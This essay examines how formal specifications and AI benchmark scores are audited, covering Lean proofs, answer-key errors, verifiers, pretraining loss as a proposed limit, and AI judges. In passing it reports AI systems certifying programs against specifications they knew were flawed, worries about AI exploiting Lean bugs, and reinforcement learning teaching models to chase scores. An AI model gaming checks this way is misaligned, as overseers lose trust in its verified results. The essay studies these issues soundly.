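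Trying to prove something is an unreliable way to find out that a specification is wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited a benchmark in which AI systems write programs in Lean and prove them correct, and found 81 flawed specifications. When three AI systems worked on those 81 tasks, the proof stage brought the flaw to light in about half of them:

| AI system | Flaws reported while proving | Programs certified against a flawed specification |
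|---|---|---|
| Claude | 44 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 33 |
| Kimi | 39 | 24 |

The systems could see the specification while they wrote the program, so they could satisfy it even where it misstated the task. They did so most often when a flaw weakened it. Claude certified a program for 13 of the 17 weakened specifications, but for only 21 of the other 64.

*DafnyCert* offers an exact test for missing requirements. It calls a specification weak if two programs that both verify against it can return different outputs for the same valid input. A specification that only requires a sorting program's output to be in order is weak, because a correct sorting program and one that always returns an empty list both satisfy it. If the tool can't certify that a specification is strong, it makes small changes to a verified program, keeps the versions that still verify, and runs them on various inputs. Different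 outputs for the same valid input are evidence of a weak specification, and anyone can inspect them without reading the proof.

Some specifications are weak on purpose. One for a route planner may allow any of several equally short routes, because the user won't mind which one they get. A strong specification can also be wrong. One that required exactly two bits per number at every size of FrodoKEM would be wrong even though it fully determined the output.

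Catching that kind of error requires comparing the specification with correct answers from another source. *AuXSpec* (2026) says earlier work in Lean did this by turning each example case into a small theorem for the computer to prove. *AuXSpec* itself uses executable postconditions and aims for feedback fast enough to train AI models on. A survey of such work in *AfterVibe* (2026) reports that this kind of checking can find mistakes that AI reviewers miss.

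*AfterVibe* extracts specifications from the conversations in which people build software with AI. It counts a specification as correct if an AI system can use it to write code that behaves like the original software. This test should reveal whether the specification left out something the software does, but it can't show whether the software does what the user wanted, because a bug in the original would become a requirement.

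FrodoKEM was a favourable case because known answers existed for every size and someone only had to run them. New software usually has no such answers, so somebody has to work them out by hand, and a person who has misunderstood the task will write examples that repeat the misunderstanding.

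## Does a reproducible benchmark score show the progress it is taken to show?

Not by itself, because a score can be perfectly reproducible and still depend on wrong answers, or measure something other than the progress people care about. Suppose a laboratory announces that its model scored 90% on a chemistry benchmark and concludes that the model can do graduate-level chemistry. Three things have to be true:

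- Anyone who repeats the test gets 90% again.
- The answer key and the scoring code are right, so 90% of the model's answers really are correct.
- Correct answers to these questions are good evidence that the model can do graduate-level chemistry.

A computer can check whether the score is reproducible, but chemists have to check the answer key. Inferring from a model's correct answers that it has an ability also requires an argument about what the questions leave out and how the model arrived at its answers.

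Even repetition takes some care, because many scores are noisy. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the shortest time on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Enough repeat runs can distinguish a real gain from noise, and whoever does them doesn't need to know how the improvement works.

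### Wrong answers in the answer key

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with 2,500 expert-level questions that a computer can grade. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for reading scientific literature, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse combined its agent Crow with independent subject experts. FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. For the other 20%, the verdict depended on how one read the question.

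The exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers made this worse by testing every question on leading AI models and rejecting it if a model gave the official answer. This removes easy questions but rarely removes those whose official answer is wrong, since a model would have to make the same mistake.

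Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answers, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. Filtering out the questions the models get right leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones. The filter alone raises the error rate from 5% of the submissions to about 21% of the exam.

After the audit, the exam's makers revised their paper and ran their own checks, which gave an error rate of 18%. On a health-focused subset, experts disagreed with the answer key on 18% of questions, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The two audits' results may therefore differ partly because they required different levels of disagreement. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

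If 29% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly will score about 71%. A 90% milestone on that benchmark would be counterproductive, because a model would most likely reach it by memorising the mistakes.

Mathematics has the same problem, even though its answers are less open to dispute. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, and another mathematician reviewed each problem before Epoch AI included it. A second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that a full audit in June 2026 found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark and cut it to 338 problems. All the models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed broadly the same.

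The stable ranking makes sense, since a wrong answer in the key lowers every good model's score by about the same amount. This is reassuring if you only want to know which model is best. But a milestone sets a threshold, and errors in the key can change whether a model reaches it.

### Checking answers that nobody knows yet

Open problems have no answer key, so a separate benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a purpose-built program, called a *verifier*, to check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. There are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill the grid, too many to try, but a computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly because there are only 222,778 pairs of rows to compare. In August 2026 a researcher from Anthropic reported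 a solution, crediting three people and Claude.

Most verifiers are more complicated than this, and some turned out to be unreliable. According to its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI withdrew two problems on 31 July 2026 because their verifiers were too likely to miss correct solutions. One problem was to find a surface with many singularities, which are points where it isn't smooth. The other was to find an algorithm that recognises knots you can undo by passing one strand through another exactly once. A month earlier, Epoch AI had found that the verifier for the surface problem couldn't handle one of the possible methods.

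Other verifiers accept strong numerical evidence instead of a proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives the example of factoring certain large whole numbers within a time limit that mathematicians think can't be met without a breakthrough. A program that does this almost certainly relies on an interesting idea, but a few successes don't prove that its method always works.

Epoch AI therefore tests each verifier on variants of the problem with known solutions, and requires a mathematician to confirm a solution before it counts in the main results. According to *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* (2026), in July 2026 Epoch AI marked a problem about a 2-adic Galois group, an object in number theory, as solved only after David Roe and David Turturean had turned the models' output into a full proof. Mathematicians also judge whether a problem is worth solving.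 Epoch AI has removed one problem that wasn't notable enough and another whose solution wouldn't have been publishable, though neither verifier was faulty.

Some of the problems are probably impossible. A verifier can only confirm that a proposed object has the right properties, so no answer can pass if no such object exists, and some objects may be too large for a computer to check. Epoch AI combined rough guesses about each problem and estimated that at least 10% and probably less than 40% have no solution that a verifier could accept. With 50 problems, that means at least 5 and probably fewer than 20, and nobody knows which ones. A milestone of solving 90% of them could easily be out of reach for any system.

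A theorem statement in Lean can avoid this difficulty by also accepting a proof that no such object exists. Epoch AI did not use Lean here because some of the problems are hard to formalize and because it wanted to test mathematical ability separately from skill at writing Lean. It also worried that AI systems might exploit obscure bugs in Lean.

HorizonMath has over 100 mostly unsolved problems, and some of its automatic checks rely on an AI system's opinion. Some problems ask for a *closed form*, an exact formula for a number. For example, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is 1.6449…, and its closed form is π²/6. The scoring code computes the proposed formula's value and compares it with a reference value to many decimal places.

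Lucky matches are only a small danger when enough digits are checked. If somebody tries a trillion formulas whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 100 will match a given number to ten decimal places by chance, but the chance that any will match it to 50 places is about 1 in 10³⁸. The greater danger is a "formula" that simply contains the digits or finds the number by solving an equation numerically, since it can match to any precision without adding anything new. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that HorizonMath uses an AI judge to reject such answers, and that even the accepted formulas are best regarded as conjectures until someone proves them. HorizonMath's own paper, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), concludes that its checks save experts a lot of work but don't entirely replace them.

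### What a correct answer is evidence of

A fixed target and a clock decide the result of the NanoGPT speedrun, so there is no answer key that could be wrong. But METR (2026) gives four reasons why a record there is hard to interpret as progress in AI research. An AI agent may have seen the idea in its training data. The list of records includes only ideas that worked, so readers can't tell how many failed. Entrants train a model with 124 million parameters, and a trick that speeds it up may not help with a model nearly a thousand times larger. Finally, the speedrun tests only pretraining, which is one part of AI research. The quality of an idea is also a matter of judgement. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the ideas from METR's AI agents were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

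*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes the test material, as with the SWE-bench Verified fixes that several models could reproduce. To check for it in its benchmark of Erdős problems, Epoch AI compares the end date of each model's training data with the dates of the published solutions. As of 29 October 2026, none of the models it had tested had training data from after June, and the problems in question were solved later than that. The models therefore can't have memorised the solutions, but they may have learned a useful partial result from an older paper. In FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it, because later solutions wouldn't be discoveries.

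A milestone about AI progress also needs a rule for who gets the credit. In August 2026 a team working with AI solved a long-standing problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃. One member thought it practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI first marked the problem as solved by humans, because it credited AI only when the core ideas came unambiguously from AI. In September it added the label "human + AI" for cases where AI was instrumental but didn't work alone. The new label can change a count of what AI has achieved even though the mathematics is the same.

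Narrow task choice is harder to fix, because some goals don't have a version that a machine can check. *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that the vast majority of open problems call for a proof of a general statement, which a purpose-built verifier can't check. So Open Problems leans towards combinatorics, number theory, and problems that ask for a specific object. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be especially good at this kind of problem. If so, success on the benchmark will overstate how good AI is at mathematics in general.

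The choice of tasks can also make a score too low. Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that AI could answer, which is why leading models did so badly at first (University of Sydney, 2026). Those models would have done badly on any questions that passed this filter, so their first scores are weak evidence of how much they knew.

Whether AI progress appears to be speeding up can depend on the tasks measured. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of AI ability and found a speed-up in three. The exception was WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such tight limits. If so, both results could be right, and whether AI is speeding up would depend on what you want it to do.

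The best-known measure of this kind is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a given AI model can complete about half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizon's doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. A claim about how fast horizons double is therefore much safer than a claim that a model has a 12-hour horizon, though a milestone would more naturally specify a horizon.

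*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* raises a more basic objection, that tasks a machine can mark as passed or failed are tidier than real work. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, it argues that models manage much shorter tasks there than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest. This counts against treating a horizon measured on well-defined tasks as the horizon for a researcher's job, though it doesn't make METR's measurements wrong.

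### A mechanical number that took experts to interpret

Language models start their training by learning to predict text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model does this on text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

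In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own codebase, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a later model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had about 0.76. With natural logarithms, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

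Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree not to go beyond a certain point, measured by loss and other metrics, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Such an agreement would depend heavily on what the measurements show.

Within days, METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the pretraining loss of 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and fitted two straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Anyone with the data can reproduce the lines, but the lines don't show why the slope changed.

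One explanation is that AI has started to speed up AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR should have considered another, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then two years of ordinary human research paid off at once. OpenAI gives a fairly similar account. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. If most of the drop came from a backlog of research, the steep line may flatten once the backlog is gone, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake.

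The curve might also partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. Programs called *tokenizers* split text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the logarithms for a passage add up to −900, the loss is 0.90 when the passage is split into 1,000 tokens but 1.00 when it is split into 900 longer ones, even if the model predicts the whole passage equally well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. However, GPT-4o came out in 2024, so that switch can't explain a bend in 2026. The same article reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. It calls this doubtful, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text.

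Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because the model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and Microsoft had access to OpenAI's private test text. Differences in training data also make comparison harder. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared models trained on different collections of text. They decided that loss on a fixed dataset couldn't support this comparison, so they used ten sets of fairly easy questions and accepted noisier results.

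The most serious objection is that loss misses much of what makes current models good. After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing its own loss curve and pointing out that loss doesn't depend on this second stage. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

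| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. OpenAI had already listed this weakness in its post, so the two companies disagree more about how much a limit can rely on loss than about what loss measures.

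The reverse also happened in 2026, when loss broke its earlier trend while two capability indexes stayed on theirs. To explain the gap, METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens when they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

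Even equal drops in loss don't mean equal progress. The loss is the sum of the text's unpredictability and the model's shortfall, and nobody knows how large the first part is. If a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70, its shortfall drops by 13% (from 0.46 to 0.40) if the text's unpredictability is 0.30, but by 38% (from 0.16 to 0.10) if it is 0.60.

Using loss as a limit would also change how developers behave. Kaplan cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded or punished based on it. A company near the limit could leave its pretraining unchanged and work on reinforcement learning instead, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Its loss would stay within the limit while its models became more capable and possibly less safe.

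### How long an audit lasts

A metric can be sound when people adopt it and become misleading later, even if its data and code don't change, because its validity depends on the systems it measures. For example, pretraining loss was a better guide to OpenAI's models before reinforcement learning became so important. A correct theorem statement doesn't have this problem. Better provers can't turn Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis into an easier problem than the one Riemann posed.

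METR can only tell where a model's ability ends if some tasks are too hard for it, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated that model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. Scoring code can also go out of date. OSWorld, which tests AI agents on using a computer, includes some tasks on real websites. When those sites changed, the scoring code looked for page elements that no longer existed, and the benchmark underestimated performance on its browser tasks by 28%.

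Formal libraries also change, so an audit of a Lean statement applies only to a particular version of the library. For example, the claim that 1 and −1 are the only real solutions of 1/x = x is false in Lean only because Mathlib gives 1/0 the junk value 0. If a future release changed that value to 5, the claim would become true without any change to its text.

But freezing the version solves this problem for a theorem. Sutherland could check that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis used the official Mathlib files byte for byte, and in that version the statement will always mean the same thing. To carry a result over to a new version, someone can copy the old definitions into it and prove that the old and new statements are equivalent, which Lean can check. There is no similar way to carry over a benchmark score. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, no one could calculate a new total from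 an old one without going back to the models' answers. Freezing the old version would have kept the scores reproducible, but it would also have left the errors uncorrected.

People can stop caring about a theorem's statement even when its meaning stays the same. The forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem has not changed meaning since 2000, but many experts no longer accept it as a substitute for the unforced one. So before declaring an old milestone met, it is worth asking experts in the field whether it is still the result people want. This doesn't require rechecking the Lean code.

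## Can automatic checks and AI reviewers take over the audit?

Automatic checks and AI reviewers can take over much of the search for errors in a specification, but the specification may still be wrong even if they find none. A program can prove that a Lean statement is false, and then nobody has to trust the program. But it can't prove that a Lean statement means the same thing as an English sentence, because English isn't a formal language. An AI model can only give an opinion on that, as a person would.

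The table lists the main methods, starting with those that replace the least human judgement:

| Method | What a find consists of | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Static checker | A warning about a risky expression | A reason to look |
| Counterexample search | Values that make the Lean statement false | Proved |
| Search for contradictory hypotheses | A proof that nothing can satisfy them | Proved |
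| Test lemma | A proof that a definition gives an unexpected answer | Proved, but the expected answer could be wrong |
| AI prover | A proof or disproof of the statement | Proved, but someone must judge whether it reveals a mistake |
| Translation back into English | A difference between two English texts | Opinion |
| AI judge | A verdict, usually with reasons | Opinion |

### Checks that need no idea of the goal

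A static checker looks for known hazards in the Lean code without comparing it with the English. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote checkers for divisions, subtractions of natural numbers, and functions such as logarithms that might receive a number outside their usual domain. Another checker looks for variables that a statement introduces but never uses, which can mean a condition was omitted.

Many warnings are harmless, so the team had AI models read the surrounding code and discard the harmless ones. On the labelled examples, Gemini 3.0 Flash was the most accurate and cost 9 cents. Of the warnings it kept, 89% were real hazards, but it discarded 14% of the real hazards. DeepSeek-V3 discarded no real hazards, but about a third of the warnings it kept were false alarms.

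Some mistakes are easier to prevent than to find. Lean can treat an undeclared name in a statement, perhaps a typo, as a new variable instead of rejecting it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this feature off so that a file with such a typo won't compile.

A counterexample search tries particular values. This statement looks harmless:

```lean
theorem back_to_n (n : ℕ) : n - 1 + 1 = n := sorry
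```

When n is 0, Lean computes 0 − 1 as 0, so the left side is 1 and the statement is false. A search that finds this value can turn it into a proof:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, n - 1 + 1 = n :=
  fun h => absurd (h 0) (by decide)
```

The kernel checks this proof like any other, so bugs in the search program don't matter. The certified findings of Ammanamanchi and colleagues include 79 counterexamples, counting each copy of a benchmark separately.

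Isabelle, another proof assistant, has had such tools for years. Its Quickcheck tries random values, while Nitpick translates a claim into a simpler logic and looks for a small finite structure in which the claim fails. Lean's richer type system makes this harder.

A search for contradictory hypotheses tries to prove `False` from the hypotheses alone. *Fyan* gives an example that human experts had approved, a Lean formalization of a textbook exercise. The exercise concerns two permutations σ and τ that move no element in common and cancel out when applied in sequence. The Lean version instead requires each element to be moved by exactly one of them. But if τ undoes σ, both move the same elements, so no permutations of a nonempty set meet the Lean conditions and the theorem is trivially true.

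If either search finds nothing, the statement may still be wrong. The search has to stop at some point, and a statement can be true and have sensible hypotheses but still express a claim other than the intended one.

### Testing definitions and trying to prove the statement

A test lemma is a small theorem about a new definition, usually showing that the definition gives the known answer in a simple case. The Formal Conjectures collection has 2,144 test statements and another 608 that record supporting facts.

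For example, a perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Someone might define this in Lean as follows:

```lean
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∑ d ∈ n.properDivisors, d = n
```

Proving that 6 satisfies this definition and 8 doesn't is easy and reassuring, but 0 also satisfies it, because Lean gives 0 an empty set of proper divisors, whose sum is 0. A formal claim that 6 is the smallest perfect number would therefore be false. Mathlib's definition avoids this by requiring n to be positive. A test at 0 would expose the mistake, but only if somebody thinks to try it and knows what the answer should be.

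AI provers can test a whole statement by trying to prove it and to disprove it. LeanFrontier, a Lean library that accepts conjectures from contributors, does a limited version of this automatically. It rejects a conjecture if a simple tactic proves it, because the question wasn't open, or disproves it, because nobody could have proved it. It also rejects conjectures that only restate a Mathlib theorem.

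*OpenFrontiers* (2026) describes a stronger version for a benchmark of 200 Lean statements. Two AI reviewers independently checked each statement. One compared it clause by clause with the original source, while the other looked for loopholes that would make it easy to prove or refute. The second reviewer can find a mistake even if both reviewers misread the source in the same way, because finding an easy proof doesn't depend on reading the source correctly.

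Deciding what a proof or disproof means still takes judgement. If Lean accepts a disproof of its version of a published theorem, the Lean statement is false, but the error may be in the translation or in the paper. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system for checking proofs in statistics papers. The system labels a Lean statement that doesn't match the paper's an "encoding error" and doesn't count it against the paper. It records a problem in the paper itself only if there is a reviewed counterexample in Lean or a second AI agent has reviewed the reasoning.

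Provers can also compare two Lean translations of the same English sentence by proving that each implies the other. But any two provable theorems trivially imply each other, because a prover can prove the second and ignore the first. A method called BEq therefore requires the proof of each statement to use the other. *Beyond Compilation* reports that BEq certified 113 of 183 pairs of translations as equivalent, including 67 pairs written in different ways. For the other 70, the search ended without showing whether they were equivalent.

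Proving two translations equivalent is especially hard when each defines its own types. *Fyan* used a related method on a benchmark where 91 of 143 reference statements define their own types, and the best score reported with the benchmark was 11.2%. A failure to prove equivalence is therefore weak evidence that the translations differ. A successful proof is stronger evidence that they are correct, but both translators could still have misread the English in the same way.

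### Translating the Lean back into English

Back-translation lets people who can't read Lean take part in the audit. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) applied it to Lean files for nine open conjectures that an AI model had solved and for four other problems. One model translated the Lean into literal mathematical English. Another compared the translation with the original conjecture and had to list specific differences, such as a missing hypothesis, a wrong quantifier or a changed conclusion.

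The first model had instructions to translate any departure from the conjecture instead of repairing it. Otherwise, a model that recognises a famous conjecture may write down the familiar version, including a condition that is missing from the Lean code.

Even a literal translation can hide a mistake. Lean's `1 / x = x` becomes "1/x = x" in English. A reader will assume this has two real solutions, but it has three in Lean, where 1/0 = 0. A function named `riemannZeta` will probably be translated as "the Riemann zeta function" unless the translator also reads its definition. Back-translation is therefore better at exposing lost conditions than bad definitions or mistakes caused by Lean's arithmetic conventions.

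### How good AI judges are

An AI judge reads the English and the Lean and decides whether they match. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 552 questions, which covered six types of error in each of 92 problems. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct, so an expert checking them would find about three false alarms for every real error.

GPT-5.2 answered 54.6% of the questions correctly, and together these figures imply about 84 real errors and 320 flags. The expert would find a real error in about 24 of every 100 flagged questions, only somewhat more than the 15 per 100 among all questions. Reading only the flagged questions would have saved about 42% of the work and missed about 8 errors.

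A much smaller share of the flags would be correct in a collection with fewer errors. GPT-5.2 raised a false alarm on about 52% of the questions that had no error. At that rate, if only 3% of the questions had an error, about 5 in every 100 flags would be correct. However, the answer key included only errors that people had already reported or fixed, so some of the "false alarms" may be real errors that nobody had noticed.

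GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both did best on errors where the Lean used the wrong mathematical concept or left out a condition, since these differences are often visible in the text. They did much worse when the Lean had all the right parts but changed how they fit together.

*Beyond Compilation* got better results from a stricter criterion, which accepts a translation only if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro give it at least 9 out of 10. The criterion matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations (91.5%). Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other on 76% to 91% of the cases, so by this measure the criterion did about as well as a person.

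The automated review's acceptances were more reliable than its rejections. The human majority confirmed 44 of its 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections. Six of the 13 rejected translations failed to compile, so only seven rejections depended on the judges, and the human majority agreed with four of those. Gemini rejected a translation of a statement about contractible spaces that every reviewer who scored it accepted.

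A judge's objections also become less reliable as the translations improve. When an agent built on GPT-5.2 did the translating, people confirmed 54 of the criterion's 67 rejections (81%). GPT-5.2 alone later graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and rejected 54 of them. A review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found that only 4 of these 54 rejections (7%) were for real translation errors. Most of the others were mistakes by the judge.

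Opus 5.5 had written some of the translations it reviewed, which is a concern. However, its reviewing method had matched human labels well on an earlier set, and some of the evidence didn't depend on a reviewer's judgment. Lean proofs showed that the two translations were equivalent in nine pairs where GPT-5.2 had graded them differently, so at least one grade in each pair was probably wrong.

### When the human standard changes

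These accuracy figures all treat human labels as correct, so they could change if the labels did. *Fyan* tested AI judges on 300 statements, half of which experts had labelled consistent with their English versions. When it rechecked the labels using its strict rule that a formal statement must restate the text, 56 of the 150 "consistent" labels changed.

Only 8 of those 56 statements weren't equivalent to the text. Another 36 were equivalent only by an argument that the reader has to supply, and 12 relied on an interpretation or assumption that the text doesn't state. The experts' error rate on the statements they passed is therefore 5% if only the 8 count as errors, or 37% if all 56 do.

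One disputed exercise asks for a proof that every normal operator on a complex inner-product space has a square root. The Lean version adds the assumption that the space is finite-dimensional. The experts accepted this version because the textbook makes that assumption throughout, but it fails under the strict rule because the exercise itself doesn't state the assumption. Someone who wants a faithful copy of the textbook will side with the experts, but anyone who uses the exercise on its own as a milestone has good reason to object, since a proof of the Lean version wouldn't cover infinite-dimensional spaces.

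*Fyan* compared two ways of using the same AI model. The direct judge reads the English and Lean versions and gives a verdict. In the Fyan system, the model breaks the English into objects, hypotheses and claims before it sees the Lean. It then pairs these parts with parts of the Lean statement and grades each match from 0 to 3. Ordinary code takes the lowest grade as the verdict, so good matches can't make up for a bad one. If the English assumes that x is greater than 0 and less than 1, but the Lean includes only the first condition, the second has no match and the omission is obvious.

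| Labels | Method | Errors missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Direct judge | 27 of 150 | 8 | 88.3% |
| Original | Fyan | 19 of 150 | 39 | 80.7% |
| Rechecked | Direct judge | 75 of 206 | 0 | 75.0% |
| Rechecked | Fyan | 46 of 206 | 10 | 81.3% |

The Fyan system missed fewer errors under both sets of labels, but whether it was more accurate overall depends on which set is used. The team that built the system also chose the stricter rule, which matches how the system grades statements, so the second comparison somewhat favours it. However, the direct judge was given the same rule and still accepted 48 of the 56 relabelled statements.

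Even with this structure, the Fyan system still depended on the model's judgement. In all 46 errors that the system missed, the model had detected a difference but classified it as harmless. The code then applied its rules correctly to the wrong classification.

For less obvious changes, the system can require a proof. If the Lean statement assumes less than the English or concludes more, proving it should also prove the original result. The system doesn't rely on the model's judgment for this, so someone has to write a second Lean statement closer to the text and prove that the first implies it. The second statement still has to match the English.

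### Palomar

Palomar, a public registry of Lean proofs, combines a mechanical check with a human-readable statement. According to the Lean FRO, Kim Morrison launched it in August 2026. Terence Tao, who sits on its scientific advisory board, announced it in *Palomar*, a post on the blog What's new. Tao's reason for the registry was that non-experts can't easily confirm that a Lean proof compiles, that no one cheated by adding axioms, and that its formal statement matches the informal one.

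The registry's tools handle the first two. Palomar's submission template puts the statement in a short challenge file, `Challenge.lean`, and the completed proof in separate files. Comparator confirms that the proof matches the statement, and nanoda checks the proof a second time. Another file records where the result came from, how much of the work was automated, and what review it has had. The registry stores a fixed version of all these files, so an author can't quietly change the statement later.

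The rules also limit how much a reader has to trust. The proof can rely on almost anything, but the statement file may import only Lean's own library, Mathlib and two other libraries, one of which is the AI-generated Tau Ceti. Palomar prominently flags any statement that uses either of those two. Each new definition needs a written explanation.

Matching the statement to the mathematics still takes judgement. According to the template, a passed check does not establish "mathematical significance, fidelity to a source, novelty, or peer review". Submissions also get an AI review, which Palomar's policy says is not expert review. *Greedy Uniformity on Trees* (2026), a paper whose Lean theorems are in the registry, reports a trust level of "high", but this does not by itself show that an expert has compared the Lean code with the paper.

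An earlier project, *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (GasStationManager, 2026), tried to include that comparison. It proposed a registry of AI-assisted proofs that would run similar automatic checks and let human experts sign off on each specification. The registry listed two collections of proofs when it was announced in February. It could easily run the checks on a thousand more, but each would still need an expert willing to sign off on it.

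### Who audits the auditor?

If one AI system writes a specification and another approves it, somebody seems to need to audit the approval. In September 2025, Niels Voss told a newcomer on the Lean community's forum that people use Lean because they don't trust AI, but that if AI also writes the definitions and theorem statements, the result "isn't actually any more safe than normal AI usage". Voss added that many people had come to the forum claiming to have solved an open problem with AI when their theorem statement was wrong.

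Adding a second AI judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%, but if they tend to miss the same errors, both could miss as many as 10%. *Beyond Compilation* suggests the overlap can be large. An expert checked 72 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Gemini had rejected only two of them, and three of the 70 that both models accepted were wrong.

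Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* answers a similar worry, about computers checking proofs, by citing Lean's separately written kernels. Those kernels don't help with auditing specifications, because they all check the proof against the same statement.

A better way to get independence is to use different kinds of evidence. A counterexample search doesn't use the English, so it can't repeat a judge's misreading of it. A prover that looks for loopholes depends on what follows from the Lean, not on anyone's interpretation of it. Test lemmas check the Lean against answers known from other sources. Two models from different companies judging the same two texts are much less independent than any of these.

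The regress also matters less for objections than for approvals. An approval is only as good as the reviewer, but anyone can check an objection that comes with a counterexample. In one exercise that *Fyan* discusses, the first five terms of an arithmetic sequence add up to 70. The sequence starts at a and goes up by d each time. Because of a missing pair of brackets, the Lean condition was

5a + kd = 70

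where k is a stray variable. The direct judge passed this. The Fyan system objected and gave values that satisfy the Lean condition but not the English one. For instance, take a = 28, d = −70 and k = 1. The left side is 140 − 70 = 70, but the first five terms of the sequence add up to −560. It doesn't matter whether the model that found this is generally reliable, since a reader can confirm it with a calculator.

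The AI audit of the *Annals of Mathematics* statements worked in much the same way. The AI models pointed to mistakes that the mathematicians had missed in their own review, and the mathematicians could then recognise them.

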